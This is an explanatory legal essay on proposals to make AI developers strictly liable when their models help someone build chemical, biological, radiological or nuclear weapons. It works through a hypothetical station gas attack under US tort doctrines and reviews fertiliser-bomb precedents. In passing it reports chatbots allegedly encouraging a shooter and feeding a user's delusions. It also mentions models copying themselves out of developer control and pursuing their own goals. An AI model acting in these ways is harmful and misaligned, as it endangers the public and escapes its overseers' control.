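# Strict liability for AI developers when their models are misused for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

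## What is being proposed, and what would it change?

Strict liability for AI-assisted weapons is a proposed rule of US tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. An AI developer would have to pay for harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that its model helped someone make, even if the developer had been careful. For most other harms people cause with AI, the victim would still have to show that the developer was careless or the model was defective. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation now called the Institute for Law and AI, proposed a version of the rule to the US Senate in November 2023.

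The rule concerns misuse, meaning a person deliberately using a model to do harm. A model that gives a patient the wrong dose because of a fault in its training raises different problems. The most likely defendants are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislative drafters need a measurable way to define this group and tend to use computing power or cost. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, sets the threshold at a training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some developers keep their models on servers they control, where they can watch for suspicious users and cut them off. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter, and they cannot cut off users after the release.

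### One attack under three rules

Suppose a man with no scientific training decides to attack a crowded railway station with a toxic chemical. He asks a commercial chatbot questions over several weeks. Its safeguards block some of them but miss others, and the answers help him solve problems that had stopped him. The attack injures two hundred people. Police arrest him, but he is in debt and owns only an old car, so he cannot compensate the victims.

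The attacker is what this debate calls a novice, a person without specialist training in the relevant science, and the increase in his ability from using the chatbot is called uplift. One of the injured, a commuter, could sue him and would surely win. But he is judgment-proof, meaning he cannot pay the damages a court awards, so she sues the developer.

The most secure basis for the commuter's claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers currently. Tort law varies by state, but California is a convenient example because its courts publish the instructions that judges read to jurors. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), she must prove that the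 developer was negligent, that she was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Nobody will dispute her injuries, so the parties will argue about negligence and causation.

To show carelessness, the commuter has to find out what the developer did, including whether it tested the model for this kind of help before release and whether anyone watched for accounts that kept asking such questions. She then has to persuade a jury that a reasonably careful developer would have done more. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. The three think a developer is plausibly liable under current law if it releases a powerful system without checking its potential for misuse or fitting reasonable safeguards,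 and a criminal then does damage that he could not have done without it. But if the developer in the station case did everything that its most careful competitors did, and the attacker happened on a gap that nobody had found, the commuter loses and pays her own medical bills.

The victim would also have to prove that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. If the developer skipped some tests that would never have revealed the gap, skipping them did not cause the harm. Under the usual definition, given in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It need not be the only cause, but it does not count if the same harm would have occurred without it, a condition lawyers call but-for causation. The developer can also argue that the attacker's crime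 was a superseding cause, a later act that ends an earlier actor's responsibility. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the developer to prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would find the crime a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.

Products liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products, would spare the commuter some of this. Lawyers often call it strict, but it mixes strict rules with rules close to negligence. She can use it only if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product. A federal trial court in Florida accepted this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but courts have split over other software, and Ramakrishnan considers the question open. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would settle it by declaring frontier models products.

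If she gets that far, she has to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect, where one item differs from the rest, hardly fits, since the attacker used the same model as everyone else, so she would have to show that the design was defective. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors might well think that an ordinary consumer expects a chatbot to refuse such questions, but the developer might reply that consumers have no settled idea of how reliable refusals are.

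California also has a risk-benefit test, which helps the commuter in one respect. Once she has shown that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. The developer would point out that tighter filters would also have turned away chemistry students and doctors. A careful developer could win or lose this argument, and I would not expect two juries to agree on it.

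Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they caused even if they were careful. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which are not in common use and remain highly risky even when done with reasonable care. California calls these activities "ultrahazardous", an older term. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. If it does, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* (2024), the victim must prove that the defendant engaged in the activity, that the victim was harmed, that the harm was of the kind one would anticipate from the activity's risk, and that the activity was a substantial factor in causing it.

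A statute on CBRN harm would settle in advance what a judge would otherwise decide. The commuter would not need to obtain the developer's test records or argue about what its competitors do. She would still have to prove causation, but only by showing that providing the model contributed to the attack, not that a particular lapse led to her injury. The developer would have to compensate her whether or not it had been careless.

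Even under strict liability, a developer might escape liability because the attacker committed a crime. In 1973 thieves broke into a store of about 80,000 pounds of explosives near Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft. Writing for the Supreme Court of Alaska in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.*, Matthews (1978) held the companies behind the store liable without any finding of fault. Burglars had broken in at least six times before, and an explosion at the site was exactly the danger that storing explosives creates. The ruling favours victims, but it comes from one state and concerns explosives. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law, keeps strict liability in place when a third party is innocent, negligent or reckless, but leaves open whether it applies to intentional acts, as vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second)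 of Torts § 522* (2016) explains. A CBRN statute should therefore state explicitly that the attacker's crime is no defence.

Small changes to the facts of the station attack alter the result:

| Facts | Negligence | Products liability | Strict liability for CBRN harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer skipped tests that would have exposed the gap | She can win | She can win if the model is a product and its design was defective | She wins |
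| The developer took all reasonable care | She loses | Uncertain | She wins |
| The attacker ran a stolen copy that the developer had guarded badly | She can win | She loses, because the developer never sold or distributed that copy | She wins if the statute covers stolen models |
| The attacker would have done the same harm without the model | She loses | She loses | She loses |

The careful developer is where the proposal matters most. In the bottom row it changes nothing.

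### The 2023 statement to the Senate

Courts are hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, so supporters of a stricter rule have reason to go to a legislature. Arnold did so on 8 November 2023, at a forum on privacy and liability in Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's series on AI. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate*, Arnold (2023) recommended that Congress make AI developers "and some deployers" (businesses that put a model to use, for instance inside their own apps) strictly liable for harms from CBRN weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure. Arnold argued that whoever creates harms this grave should bear their cost by default.

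Critical infrastructure includes energy and water systems, and someone can attack it without a weapon in the ordinary sense. A hacker who used a model to shut down a waterworks would trigger the same strict liability rule as the man in the station.

The recommendation is one sentence long, with three more sentences supporting it. Congress would have had to decide which deployers to include, how much a model must contribute before its developer pays, and whether to cap damages. Arnold did not limit the recommendation to frontier developers, so as written it would also cover a small company or a university laboratory.

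Arnold was more tentative about stolen and open weights. Anyone who holds a model's weights can strip out its safeguards and strengthen its dangerous abilities, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked a week after its announcement. Arnold asked Congress to consider two options: strict liability for harm from malicious use of stolen systems and open weights, or a duty to keep weights secure. Arnold acknowledged that if strict liability covered only theft, a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights. Possible remedies were a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they met set conditions, or a rule that applied only to the largest developers and spared smaller open-source projects. The strict liability option was also not limited to CBRN harm, so if Congress had adopted it in full, a developer could have been strictly liable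 for an ordinary fraud committed with its open-weight model.

Arnold also wanted to require developers to test their models for abilities that people could misuse, and to build safeguards that consistently prevent misuse and are hard to remove. A government agency would update the details. These duties would matter most for harms still governed by negligence rather than strict liability. When a defendant has broken a statute meant to protect people like the victim, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A victim of a lesser misuse could then show that the developer skipped a required test, and would need experts less to explain what a careful developer does.

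Two further recommendations dealt with who pays when several companies are responsible. Suppose the attacker had used a small firm's study app that ran on the developer's model. Under joint and several liability, the commuter could claim the full amount from any responsible party, and the companies would then settle the shares among themselves. She would choose the developer because it has the money. But the developer might have an indemnification clause in its contract with the small firm, which would require the firm to cover the developer's losses. Arnold expected the leading developers to have enough bargaining power to insist on such clauses, and asked Congress to limit them. Developers could still promise to cover their users.

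Most other harms would stay under ordinary tort law, with some fixes. Congress would declare AI systems to be products, preserve claims under state law, and make clear that Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect generative AI. A patient misdiagnosed by a hospital's AI system would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and so, in general, would the victim of a theft. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner later breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks it highly implausible that the developer should pay merely for releasing the model. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) similarly argues for applying negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting.

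Besides CBRN weapons and critical infrastructure, Arnold's statement to the Senate recommended strict liability for harm from certain autonomous behaviour, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control, alters itself, spreads, or pursues goals of its own. Such harm need not involve a human attacker, so the recommendation extends beyond misuse. A rule for CBRN weapons alone would be narrower. It would also overlap only in part with the Future of Life Institute's 2026 bill, which covers catastrophic harm of any kind, with or without a weapon, but sets a minimum of 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries where the harm is to people. A CBRN attack that injured 200 people at a railway station and killed none would fall below that minimum, but a CBRN rule without a minimum would cover it.

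## What would a US court do today if a model had helped to make such a weapon?

The commuter injured in the station attack would probably sue for negligence first, add a products liability claim, and ask the court to treat the model's release as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would respond with a motion to dismiss, which requires the judge to take every factual claim in the complaint as true and decide whether the law offers a remedy. If it does not, the case ends before the commuter sees any of the developer's internal documents. The closest precedents are two suits over fertiliser bombs, and the plaintiffs lost both at this stage.

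### The fertiliser suits

On 26 February 1993 terrorists set off a bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center and killed six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued three companies that it said had made or sold the fertiliser in the bomb. Its complaint listed reasons why they should have foreseen the danger. An explosion of the same kind of fertiliser had killed 468 people at Texas City about fifty years earlier, and anti-war protesters had used it to bomb a university building in Wisconsin. In 1968 an inventor had patented a cheap additive that stopped it from detonating, and the method had been free to use since 1985. Several European countries had restricted untreated fertiliser. American manufacturers had fought state bills that would have required the additive.

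The judges assumed that all of this was true and dismissed the suit anyway. In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the companies owed the Port Authority no duty of care. Under its ruling, a company that makes a raw material that is harmless in itself does not have to stop a buyer from turning it into something dangerous, or prevent a crime that is entirely foreign to the product's purpose.

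The Third Circuit did not have to choose between New Jersey and New York law because the suit failed under both, but the difference between the two matters for AI. New Jersey holds manufacturers liable for misuse that was objectively foreseeable. The court held that, given one accident, one attack in the United States and scattered attacks abroad, a bombing like this was no more than a remote possibility. The companies' own knowledge of the earlier attacks did not help the Port Authority, because the test is what the industry could reasonably have anticipated. New York law is less favorable to victims. Its courts had refused to hold a drug company liable when someone put cyanide into its capsules, even though a criminal had done the same thing four years before. They had also refused to hold a manufacturer liable after someone removed the safety guards from its machine, however foreseeable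 the removal was.

The Port Authority lost on causation as well. The judges treated the terrorists' acts as superseding events that broke the causal link between the fertiliser companies and the harm. They also rejected the argument that the companies should have warned dealers to check on buyers, partly because the court could not presume a warning would have stopped such determined men.

The second suit followed the bombing of the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City in April 1995. Victims sued ICI Explosives, alleging that it had sold an explosive-grade product labelled as fertiliser and that one of the bombers had bought it under a false name at a farm cooperative in McPherson, Kansas. Judge David Russell dismissed the suit in W.D. Oklahoma's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc* (1996), a ruling of the federal trial court for the western part of the state. Under Oklahoma law a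 later act cuts off the first company's responsibility if it meets three conditions:

1. It is independent of what the company did. Russell found that selling fertiliser neither invites a bombing nor leads to one in the ordinary course of things.
2. It is enough by itself to bring about the harm. Russell thought the bombing qualified even if the product had made it possible.
3. It was not reasonably foreseeable. ICI could foresee that some terrorist somewhere might use fertiliser in a bomb, but Russell wanted something more specific than that.

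Russell also held that ICI had no duty to guard against the bombing. Oklahoma law does impose that duty where a company's own act exposes people to a recognisably high risk of crime. Russell thought the risk was slight, because the ordinary buyer at a Kansas cooperative is a farmer and ICI knew nothing about the cooperative's customers. He wrote that ICI would have had more reason to expect a bombing if it had sold the product in New York or Washington, labelled as explosive grade.

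The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in 1998, and the Third Circuit relied on its reasoning the next year. William Hoeveler, one of the three judges in the World Trade Center case, agreed with the result but wrote that both precedents rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the finding that nobody could have foreseen the crime. He warned that the law might come to impose new duties as attacks multiplied and companies left known safeguards unused. His warning fits New Jersey and Oklahoma law well but New York law less well, because New York courts had denied a duty even where the crime was foreseeable.

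### A chatbot and a sack of fertiliser

An AI developer would say that it is in the same position. It sells a lawful, general-purpose product to a huge number of people, nearly all of whom use it harmlessly. The man in the station case, not the developer, formed the plan, obtained the chemical and carried out the attack.

But a fertiliser company never meets the person who buys from a dealer, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers has access to the attacker's account and several weeks of his questions. It can refuse to answer or close the account. Russell's reasoning relied on ICI's ignorance of the cooperative's customers, and a developer can plead ignorance only if nobody looked at the record or the man hid his purpose well. The developer's best reply is that a company with a very large number of users cannot have people read every conversation, and that an automated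 monitor will sometimes miss a man who asks for help in small, innocent-looking pieces.

The fertiliser was also the same in every sack, and the bombers had to change it before it would explode, whereas a chatbot writes each answer for the person who asked. An answer that solves a problem that had stopped the attacker is useful for the weapon when it leaves the developer's server, and nobody has to alter it. The rule that protects makers of raw materials therefore fits a chatbot's answer less well, though it still has some force because an answer injures no one until somebody acts on it.

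The two industries differ most on foreseeability. AI developers have said publicly for years that they worry about this kind of misuse. Ramakrishnan notes that, in voluntary commitments the White House published in September 2023, companies promised to test their models for misuse, including ways a model might make weapons easier to develop or acquire. New Jersey judges ask what the industry could anticipate, and a promise shared by several leading companies is good evidence of that. But the Third Circuit looked mainly at past incidents, and found several decades of them too few. A judge who looks for earlier attacks in which a chatbot helped someone make a chemical weapon may find none. Whether the station attack was foreseeable could depend on whether the judge gives more weight to the industry's warnings or to the lack of earlier attacks.

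An open-weight model is much closer to the sack of fertiliser, because after release the developer cannot close accounts or monitor conversations. If the attacker strips out the model's safeguards, he has altered the product, and a New York judge could compare him to the person who took the guards off the machine. The commuter would have to argue that removing safeguards from a model is so easy and so common that releasing the weights was itself careless. That argument would have a better chance in New Jersey or California, because foreseeability did not matter in New York's machine case.

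### Duty and breach

California, whose jury instructions supplied the rules for the station case, presumes that people owe others reasonable care when they create a risk, but its courts can make exceptions on grounds of public policy. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the state's supreme court held that employers have no duty to prevent workers from carrying Covid-19 home to their families. Infection was foreseeable, but the court feared the burden that so much liability would place on businesses and the community. Ramakrishnan cites the case to illustrate a familiar limit on negligence claims, and thinks judges should perhaps use such rulings to dismiss many misuse claims against AI developers early. Courts have also protected ordinary sales in this way, for instance by ruling that a car dealer need not check whether a customer has a driving licence.

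Some people in the AI industry would go further and exempt the developers of general-purpose models from all responsibility for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. It is harder to decide how far the duty should extend, but a CBRN case favours the victim. The potential harm is extreme, and a court could recognise a duty to take care over this narrow class of requests without making developers responsible for every fraud or burglary that a chatbot made easier.

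Several suits over shootings now raise the duty question. A woman who sued OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Victims of a mass shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI, in California. The company argues that the law should not hold it to the standard of psychotherapists, who in some circumstances must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

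The commuter can partly avoid that argument. A duty to warn the police concerns what a company should do about a dangerous person it knows of, whereas her main complaint is that the developer's model helped the man. Courts are generally more willing to find a duty when the defendant contributed to the danger than when it only failed to rescue someone. If her complaint were instead that the developer had noticed the man, closed his account and told nobody, she would need to rely on the psychotherapist cases or something like them.

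If the judge finds a duty, the commuter has to prove that the developer breached it, and she could point to precautions other companies have taken. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with safeguards that passed questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. OpenAI has limited some of its models' cybersecurity abilities to users who verify their identity. Ramakrishnan describes both arrangements, and a jury could take them as evidence that precautions beyond a simple filter were available. The developer could answer that these precautions were designed mainly to prevent hacking, or that they were too new for a reasonable company to have copied.

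Ramakrishnan also proposes a change in negligence law that would help some victims with this step. If a model did something that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a person did it, the jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already draw such inferences in other accidents, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

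Suppose the man told the chatbot that he planned to attack a station with gas, and it helped him anyway. A human chemist who did that would be an accomplice, so under the proposal the commuter could reach the jury without proving which test or filter had failed. If the man posed as a student and spread his questions over several weeks, he might have fooled an honest chemist too, and the inference of negligence would be weak. No court has to adopt the proposal, and the most careful developers would still have a defence under it.

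### The attacker's crime

A developer that had been careless would still argue that the attack was a superseding cause. The commuter would have trouble contesting the first two of Oklahoma's three conditions for one. The man had already decided to attack when he opened the chatbot, which makes his crime independent in Russell's sense. Russell also thought a crime could be "adequate of itself" even if the defendant's product had facilitated it, so she might lose on the second condition even if she proved that the chatbot was indispensable. She would have to win on the third, by showing that the attack was foreseeable.

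Her position would be better if the model had encouraged him. Russell defined an independent act as one that the company's conduct did not invite. Fertiliser cannot invite an attack, but plaintiffs say that chatbots have invited violence. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusion that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the estate's suit, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one brought on the mother's behalf in state court. Seeborg found the two different enough to proceed side by side, but did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

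In California, where the developer has to prove that the crime was highly unusual, the commuter would cite section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It says that a crime does not free a careless defendant from liability if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. The commuter would say that a developer filters questions about chemical weapons because someone might want to use one, so an attack with one cannot be an unexpected interruption.

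This seems the better argument, at least where the developer ran the model itself and omitted a precaution that its competitors took. But the victims in Oklahoma City also cited section 449, and they lost. Russell agreed that a fertiliser bomb somewhere in the United States was foreseeable but held that this was not enough. In the station case, a judge sympathetic to the victims would describe the risk broadly, as an attack by someone the model had helped. A sceptical judge would describe it as a gas attack on this station by a man with no scientific training, and almost any crime looks extraordinary when described in that much detail.

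Proving that the developer broke a safety statute would not necessarily save her claim either. The Oklahoma victims alleged that ICI had broken federal and Kansas rules on selling explosives. Russell held that the product was not legally an explosive, and that the victims would have had to prove causation even if ICI had broken the rules. He added that Kansas had passed its rules to protect people in Kansas, so they did not cover the victims in the Murrah building. If other judges read AI statutes as narrowly, a California law on testing models might do little to help passengers at a station in Chicago.

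The plaintiff must first show that the attack would not have happened without the model's help, which may be the hardest thing for her to prove. If she can prove both that and a specific lapse by the developer, the fertiliser cases do not defeat her claim.

### Product, publisher or speaker

A products liability claim requires a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, gives the commuter limited help. The federal trial court in Florida let the product claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas and expressions in the chatbot's messages. The commuter would therefore attack the developer's filters, its monitoring and its decision to give every user the same abilities, and say as little as possible about the content of the answers. Separating design from content may be difficult, because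 a filter fails by letting certain content through.

In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Even if a court treated a model as a product, the commuter would still face unfavourable precedent. The fertiliser was undoubtedly a product, but the Third Circuit found that it was fit for its intended use.

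Section 230 would protect a web forum from liability if a user posted instructions for a weapon. A chatbot's answer is different because the statute does not protect content that the company helped to create or develop, even in part. The developer could reply that the answer only repackages what other people wrote on the web. That argument would be more convincing if the chatbot had quoted a page word for word than if it had diagnosed what went wrong with the attacker's own attempt. The defence looks weak in the station case.

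The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle, since it strongly protects books and lectures on dangerous subjects. The leading case in favor of liability is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published a manual for contract killers, and a man followed it when he murdered three people in Maryland. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not prevent the victims' families from suing Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

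For the purposes of its motion, however, Paladin had made the unusual concession that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. No mainstream AI developer would concede that, and its usage rules and safeguards would be evidence against it. The commuter would do better to argue that the case is about advice rather than publishing. A chatbot that works through one man's practical problems with him over several weeks is more like a hired consultant than an author, and professionals who give careless advice usually cannot defend themselves on the ground that advice is speech.

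The judge in *Garcia* declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Other judges will soon have to take a position. A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has told the court there that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of several of the Florida suits, arguing that established law does not recognise the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A decision in those cases would be the best guide yet to the station case, although a gun attack requires much less technical help than a chemical one.

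### Strict liability without a new statute

If the developer was careful, the commuter's remaining hope is to persuade the court that releasing the model was an abnormally dangerous activity. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors, which judges weigh together. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI satisfy them. Applied to the release of a model that can help someone make a CBRN weapon, they give each side something to work with:

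| Factor in section 520 | The commuter's argument | The developer's argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of some harm | Among very many users, a few will want a weapon | Almost every conversation is harmless |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | A successful attack could injure hundreds of people or more | Many attempts would fail whatever the model said |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Even the best filters miss some requests | A developer can withhold the ability or restrict it to vetted users |
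| Activity not in common usage | Only a few companies train models this capable | The public uses chatbots every day, and rivals soon catch up |
| Activity inappropriate to the place | The model is available in every crowded city | The factor concerns physical sites, such as a quarry near houses |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | The public gains little from answers that help with weapons | The same model teaches chemistry and helps doctors |

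Much depends on how the judge describes the activity. It could be "offering a chatbot", which is common, useful and mostly safe, or "giving the public a system that can guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon", which is none of these. The restatement does not settle which description to use. The second description, the commuter's, is at least closer to how courts treat explosives, where they assess blasting rather than construction in general.

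The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* replaces the six factors with a two-part test. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The test omits the activity's value to the community. This helps the commuter, because she no longer has to weigh the attack against all the good the model does.

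The first part of the test is harder for her to meet. It concerns the risk that remains when *everyone* is careful, so read literally, it excludes dangers that exist only because of crime, such as a gas attack on a station. She could answer that the drafters had in mind accidents between careful people, not products whose main danger is deliberate misuse. She could also cite *Yukon Equipment*, the 1978 Alaska decision that held companies strictly liable after thieves blew up their explosives store. But stored explosives can go off without any crime, so storing them passes the test on other grounds, whereas a model that answers questions about chemistry does not release gas by accident.

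Section 20 also requires the plaintiff to show that the activity is not in common usage, and her strict liability claim fails if she cannot. She may still fail even though only a handful of companies train frontier models. The restatement's commentary treats the distribution of electricity and gas as common, even where one company does all of it in a town, because the wires and pipes run to nearly every home. Chatbots have become widespread in much the same way.

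Gabriel Weil and Henson have made the fullest case that the doctrine can nonetheless cover AI. Weil, in work that Ramakrishnan discusses, argues that courts should treat training and releasing the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, however much care they take. Henson draws on the history of nuclear power, whose inventors, like AI's, admitted that they did not fully understand the harm it could do. She argues that negligence depends on foreseeable risks, and that AI is too unpredictable for victims to show what a developer should have foreseen.

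Henson's evidence, however, comes from a very different case. She applies the six factors to a tool that hospitals use to pick out patients who need extra care. The tool favoured White patients over Black ones, and it did this harm in normal use, without criminal misuse. She concludes that it may on balance count as abnormally dangerous, but she also proposes that for AI, courts drop two of the factors, common usage and appropriateness to the place. A judge could read the proposal as a sign that current law does not quite fit. Her argument from unpredictability also applies poorly to CBRN weapons. Developers foresee help with such weapons well enough to test for it, and section 20 requires a foreseeable risk in any case.

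Ramakrishnan accepts that the ability to design or synthesise new pathogens without human help is plausibly "abnormally dangerous" in the ordinary sense of the words. But he doubts that courts can use the doctrine against developers, first because they apply it to people who use dangerous things and generally not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, the Supreme Court of Oregon required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. The commentary to section 20 treats gun sales the same way. Russell followed it in the Oklahoma City case when he refused to extend strict liability from people who use explosives to companies that sell them, though the victims had not contested that point.

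This is a strong objection to strict liability for open weights, which a developer hands over much as a shop hands over a gun. It is less clearly right for a hosted chatbot, because the developer keeps the model and runs it on its own machines each time the attacker asks a question. A court could therefore call the developer the user of the dangerous thing, rather than its supplier, and the attacker a customer. That might not overcome the reasoning in *Burkett*, since the injury still came from what the customer did with the answers.

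Stolen weights are a different case because the developer has sold nothing. *Yukon Equipment* favours the victim, since the defendants there were only storing the explosives that the thieves used. The developer could cite *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013) in response. In that case, the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make the owner automatically liable when someone else takes it and commits a crime. A judge would have to decide whether model weights are more like the explosives in *Yukon Equipment* or the gun in *Bridges*.

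Ramakrishnan's second objection is that as more developers at home and abroad train models with the same dangerous abilities, the activity will look increasingly like one in common usage. He cites a prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that openly available Chinese models would match the company's advanced hacking abilities within a year and a half. If CBRN abilities follow the same course, the commuter's claim gets weaker with every competitor that releases a comparable model. She could reply that having an ability is different from letting the public use it. If most developers block help with chemical weapons, such help remains rare however many models could give it, though this reply fails if unguarded open-weight models become normal.

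Ramakrishnan also doubts that judges could say where abnormal danger begins. In his example of hacking, a model that attacks a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in complicated code is harder to classify, and one that finds flaws in simple code is harder still. The same difficulty arises in separating a model that teaches chemistry from one that helps with a chemical weapon. Judges would have to weigh how much risk each ability adds against how good the reasons are for releasing it, and he points out that negligence law already does this more openly.

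Ramakrishnan's doctrinal objections are persuasive as a prediction of how courts would rule today. A trial judge in California or New York who followed the existing cases would most likely reject the strict liability claim and require the commuter to prove carelessness. Tort law is mainly state law, so one state's supreme court could decide otherwise, but its ruling would bind only the courts that apply that state's law. These objections do not bind legislatures, as Ramakrishnan says, and the judges in the World Trade Center case left any expansion of the manufacturers' duty to lawmakers.

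## Why should these weapons have a stricter rule than other harms?

In the 2023 statement to the Senate, Arnold gave one reason for the exception, that some harms are "so egregious" that their creators should bear the cost. Arnold also cited one precedent, the strict liability that Congress had already imposed for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. Arnold's reason is too general to justify the proposal. A mass shooting is also egregious, but the company that made the rifle ordinarily owes the victims nothing. A defender of the rule has to explain how CBRN weapons differ from rifles, and why a developer that never wanted the attack should pay for it.

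The precedent is weaker than it sounds because the main federal law on such releases does not cover compensation for injured people. Courts read that law, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), as imposing strict liability, but its liability section makes the owner of a polluted site pay only for the clean-up, damage to natural resources and studies of the effects on people's health. If a leaking plant had poisoned the commuter, its owner would owe the government for removing the chemicals, but she would have to sue for her hospital bills under ordinary tort law.

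CERCLA is also more forgiving about attacks than about accidents. A company owes nothing if an act of war was the sole cause of the release, and a federal appeals court applied that defence to contamination from the September 11 attack on the World Trade Center. It also owes nothing if it proves that an outsider was the sole cause, that it handled the chemical with due care, and that it took precautions against what outsiders could foreseeably do. If Congress copied that clause into a CBRN statute, a careful developer could argue that it owed nothing for the station attack, which is the very case the statute is meant to change. (The clause does not cover outsiders who act in connection with a contract they have with the company, so the attacker's acceptance of the chatbot's terms of service might defeat the defence. A thief with a stolen copy has accepted nothing.)

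Congress also limited the cost in other ways. For most sites, CERCLA caps damages at $50 million on top of clean-up costs, unless wilful misconduct or a breach of safety rules led to the release. It also bars recovery for the use of a registered pesticide. The statute is a fair precedent for a strict rule about a dangerous class of substances, but it supports the developer's side on whether careful companies should pay for other people's attacks.

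### Laws on weapons and weapons knowledge

The laws on the weapons themselves are a better precedent for treating them separately. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons, and federal statutes make it a crime to develop or possess one. The U.S. Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* extends this to radiological weapons, and sets a prison term of up to 20 years for knowingly supporting a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme. The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2012) makes it an offence even to threaten to use such a weapon. Unlike a rifle, which an American may keep for hunting or self-defence, a chemical weapon has no lawful private use.

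The bans on chemical and biological weapons depend mostly on purpose. A toxic chemical that is lawful in a factory becomes unlawful when someone means to poison people with it, and anyone may read about its properties in a library. Only nuclear weapons have a general rule about knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and the production of their special materials, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because it is classified as soon as anyone works it out, even from public sources. Someone who passes it on intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*.

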